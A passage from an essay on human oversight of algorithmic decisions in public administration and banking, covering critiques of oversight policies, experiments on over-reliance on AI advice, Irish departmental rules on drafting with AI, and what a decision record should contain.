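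American bank supervisors have put more emphasis on who questions a model. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough influence to get it changed. JPMorgan's model reviewers in the London Whale case met only part of this description, because the office used the model without making the change they had required.

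Challenging a model and reviewing its individual results catch different errors, so an institution that does only one will miss some. A specialist who tests a credit model on thousands of past loans may discover that it underestimates self-employed people's incomes, which a loan officer could hardly infer from one application. The loan officer may know that a particular shop has just lost its main customer, which the specialist could not learn from the model.

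### Does the human make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human input. Green writes that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate, because an agency can answer every criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. Vendors, and the senior managers who chose the tool, can then avoid responsibility for it.

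Cigna's defenders could have pointed to a doctor's signature on every refusal, and adding a manual step did not make the Robodebt debts lawful. These cases fit Green's account, but they do not show how often an oversight rule leads an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Testing that would require comparing purchasing decisions made with and without such a rule.

Under Green's proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead.

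Some researchers think Green's first objection is too general. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the outcome, suitable information, control over their own actions and the right intentions. Polish job counsellors had too little time and information, but staff in Allegheny County could correct many scores from the original records. People can oversee software under some conditions, but a law cannot create those conditions just by requiring a human decision-maker.

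Johann Laux accepts more of the criticism. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023), he suggests designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased, and having other people check their work. An agency could follow both his proposal and Green's by justifying a tool in public and also checking its reviewers. Doing both would cost more, which might deter a city that bought the software to save money.

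Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, extends Green's concern to AI agents that pursue goals with little supervision. By the time a person reviews their output, someone has already decided what the agents should aim for and which data they may use. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the output while leaving those earlier choices unexamined. He wants governments to set limits in advance, partly through supplier contracts, which could require a system to balance efficiency against fairness between neighbourhoods.

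His argument is strongest where the goal itself causes the harm, as it did when officials asked ChatGPT whether grants related to diversity. His Allegheny County example is less convincing. He lists the county's child-protection score among tools that do not wait for human approval, but staff there decided each case and often disagreed with the program.

### Trials of remedies

One simple remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Some had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI tool's. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often and took no longer.

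But they agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it. The remedy is therefore more useful for protecting independence than for improving accuracy.

An invented example shows how the two aims can conflict. Suppose caseworkers who see the advice immediately follow it in 95 percent of cases when it is right and 80 percent when it is wrong. Deciding before they see the advice lowers those figures to 90 and 60 percent. If the advice is right in 90 percent of cases and every case has a yes-or-no answer, deciding first reduces overall accuracy from 87.5 to 85 percent. But it raises the chance of a correct decision from 20 to 40 percent for claimants whose cases received wrong advice. At these rates, deciding first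 would improve overall accuracy only if the advice were wrong in more than 20 percent of cases.

An office may still prefer the lower average, because a recorded first opinion is evidence that somebody considered the claim. In a group, first votes also keep the members' errors independent. A trial with individuals cannot detect this benefit.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways to make people think about an AI's suggestions. Its 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce the meal's carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click a button to request it. The rest of those with AI help saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation or the AI's stated confidence.

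People relied less on wrong suggestions with designs that interrupted them than with designs that only explained the AI's answer, but the interruptions did not eliminate this reliance. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which resembles the reaction to the interactive devil's advocate in the group experiments. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. If an office introduced such an interface, the staff who most needed it might therefore benefit least, and nearly all staff might complain about it.

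Choosing an ingredient takes seconds and affects nobody else. A caseworker who faces the same delay on every claim might spend it reading the file for the first week, and answering emails after that.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a test closer to the situations that Article 14 covers. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system's recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

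Reading each file carefully might not have helped much. Suppose a program refuses 30 percent of women and 20 percent of men with the same qualifications. A third of the women's refusals are due to the program's bias, but nothing in an individual file shows which ones. To detect the bias, someone has to compare the results for many applicants, which a reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot do.

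The experiment does not support removing the AI either, because without it the participants' decisions reflected their own biases. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Making the tool fairer thus reduced bias more than relying on people to correct an unfair one, at least for the type of bias the designers had anticipated.

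### Irish rules on drafting with AI

Many uses of language models fall outside these legal categories. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that the AI Act's high-risk duties do not automatically apply when someone uses an unlisted system in a sensitive way. When an official asks a general assistant to find facts for a briefing, the only relevant rule may be the department's own.

Irish ministers described their departments' rules in answers to a member of parliament, which The Irish Times reported in April 2026. Most departments said that AI must not write official documents, but the details varied:

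- Finance allowed AI only as an aid, and not to generate speeches, memos for the government or answers to parliament.
- Enterprise allowed initial drafts and held staff "100 per cent responsible" for the result.
- Transport banned AI from drafting answers to parliament but allowed it to produce first drafts of some other documents.
- Children required human oversight and disclosure of any AI-generated content.
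- Health did not allow generative AI for official work without an approved business case and a risk assessment.
- Public Expenditure gave all its staff Microsoft Copilot Chat and allowed it for initial background research.

*Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reported in August that civil servants still could not use AI to generate answers for TDs, the members of the lower house of the Irish parliament.

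A ban on drafting with AI is useful because an official who writes an answer herself has to decide what to include and may notice what she does not know. But it would not have stopped the invented football match in Birmingham, which came from a search that Ireland's Department of Public Expenditure would have allowed as background research. Requiring staff to find an independent source for every fact they take from AI would address that error more directly.

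Disclosure would also have helped if it had covered research as well as generated text, because members of Birmingham's advisory group could have asked who had checked the match. Making staff fully responsible lets a forum identify whom to blame, but it doesn't give readers a reason to look for a mistake beforehand.

The ministers' answers describe policy but do not show whether staff follow it. Birmingham's chief constable also denied that his force used AI. A department could learn more by comparing a sample of published answers with records of what staff typed into Copilot.

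### A record that could show real review

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government departments to publish information about the algorithms they use. Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, says that public bodies find it hard to test language models, partly because they often lack sets of questions with known good answers. Her panel advises the government but cannot certify that any public body uses AI responsibly. The hardship claimant can learn from a public register that the city uses a score, but not what the committee did with hers.

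For that, a court would need a record of the individual decision. The table lists what it should contain.

| Entry in the record | What a forum could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The software's version, the data it received and its exact output | Whether the advice was wrong and who could have known |
| Each member's view before seeing the advice | Whether anyone had formed an independent opinion |
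| Which documents each member opened, when and for how long | Whether they could have seen the contrary evidence |
| The reasons for the decision, with the facts that support them | Whether the reasons concern this claimant |
| Objections and what happened to them | Whether people could disagree in practice |
| The time and workload on that day | Whether the reviewers had a fair chance to do their job |

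The office must create these entries before or during the decision. The report that Birmingham's police wrote after the first decision shows how unreliable a later justification can be. Reasons drafted by a language model also need a label, because a forum might otherwise take them for evidence of what the committee thought.

People should have to record as much of their reasoning when they agree with the software as when they disagree. In Poland, counsellors had to justify their decision only when they changed a profile. If agreeing had also required a sentence about the person's circumstances, accepting the program's answer would at least not have saved them work.

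Even a detailed log can be manipulated. Someone can leave a file open without reading it, or paste the same reasons into every case. *Artificial intelligence in the exercise of public authority and the democratic accountability* (2026) treats the record of a decision as only one part of a broader standard, which also includes genuine oversight, an explanation of the system's role and effective review by a court.

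An office can test its reviewers as well as log their work. It could add invented claims with deliberately wrong scores to the normal queue, so that no real claimant would be harmed. A reviewer who catches only 30 percent of such errors would have just a 3 percent chance of missing ten in a row, so ten straight misses would be strong evidence that she was signing without checking, or that she could not have found the errors from the files. The log would help to distinguish these explanations by showing whether she had opened the documents that contradicted the scores.
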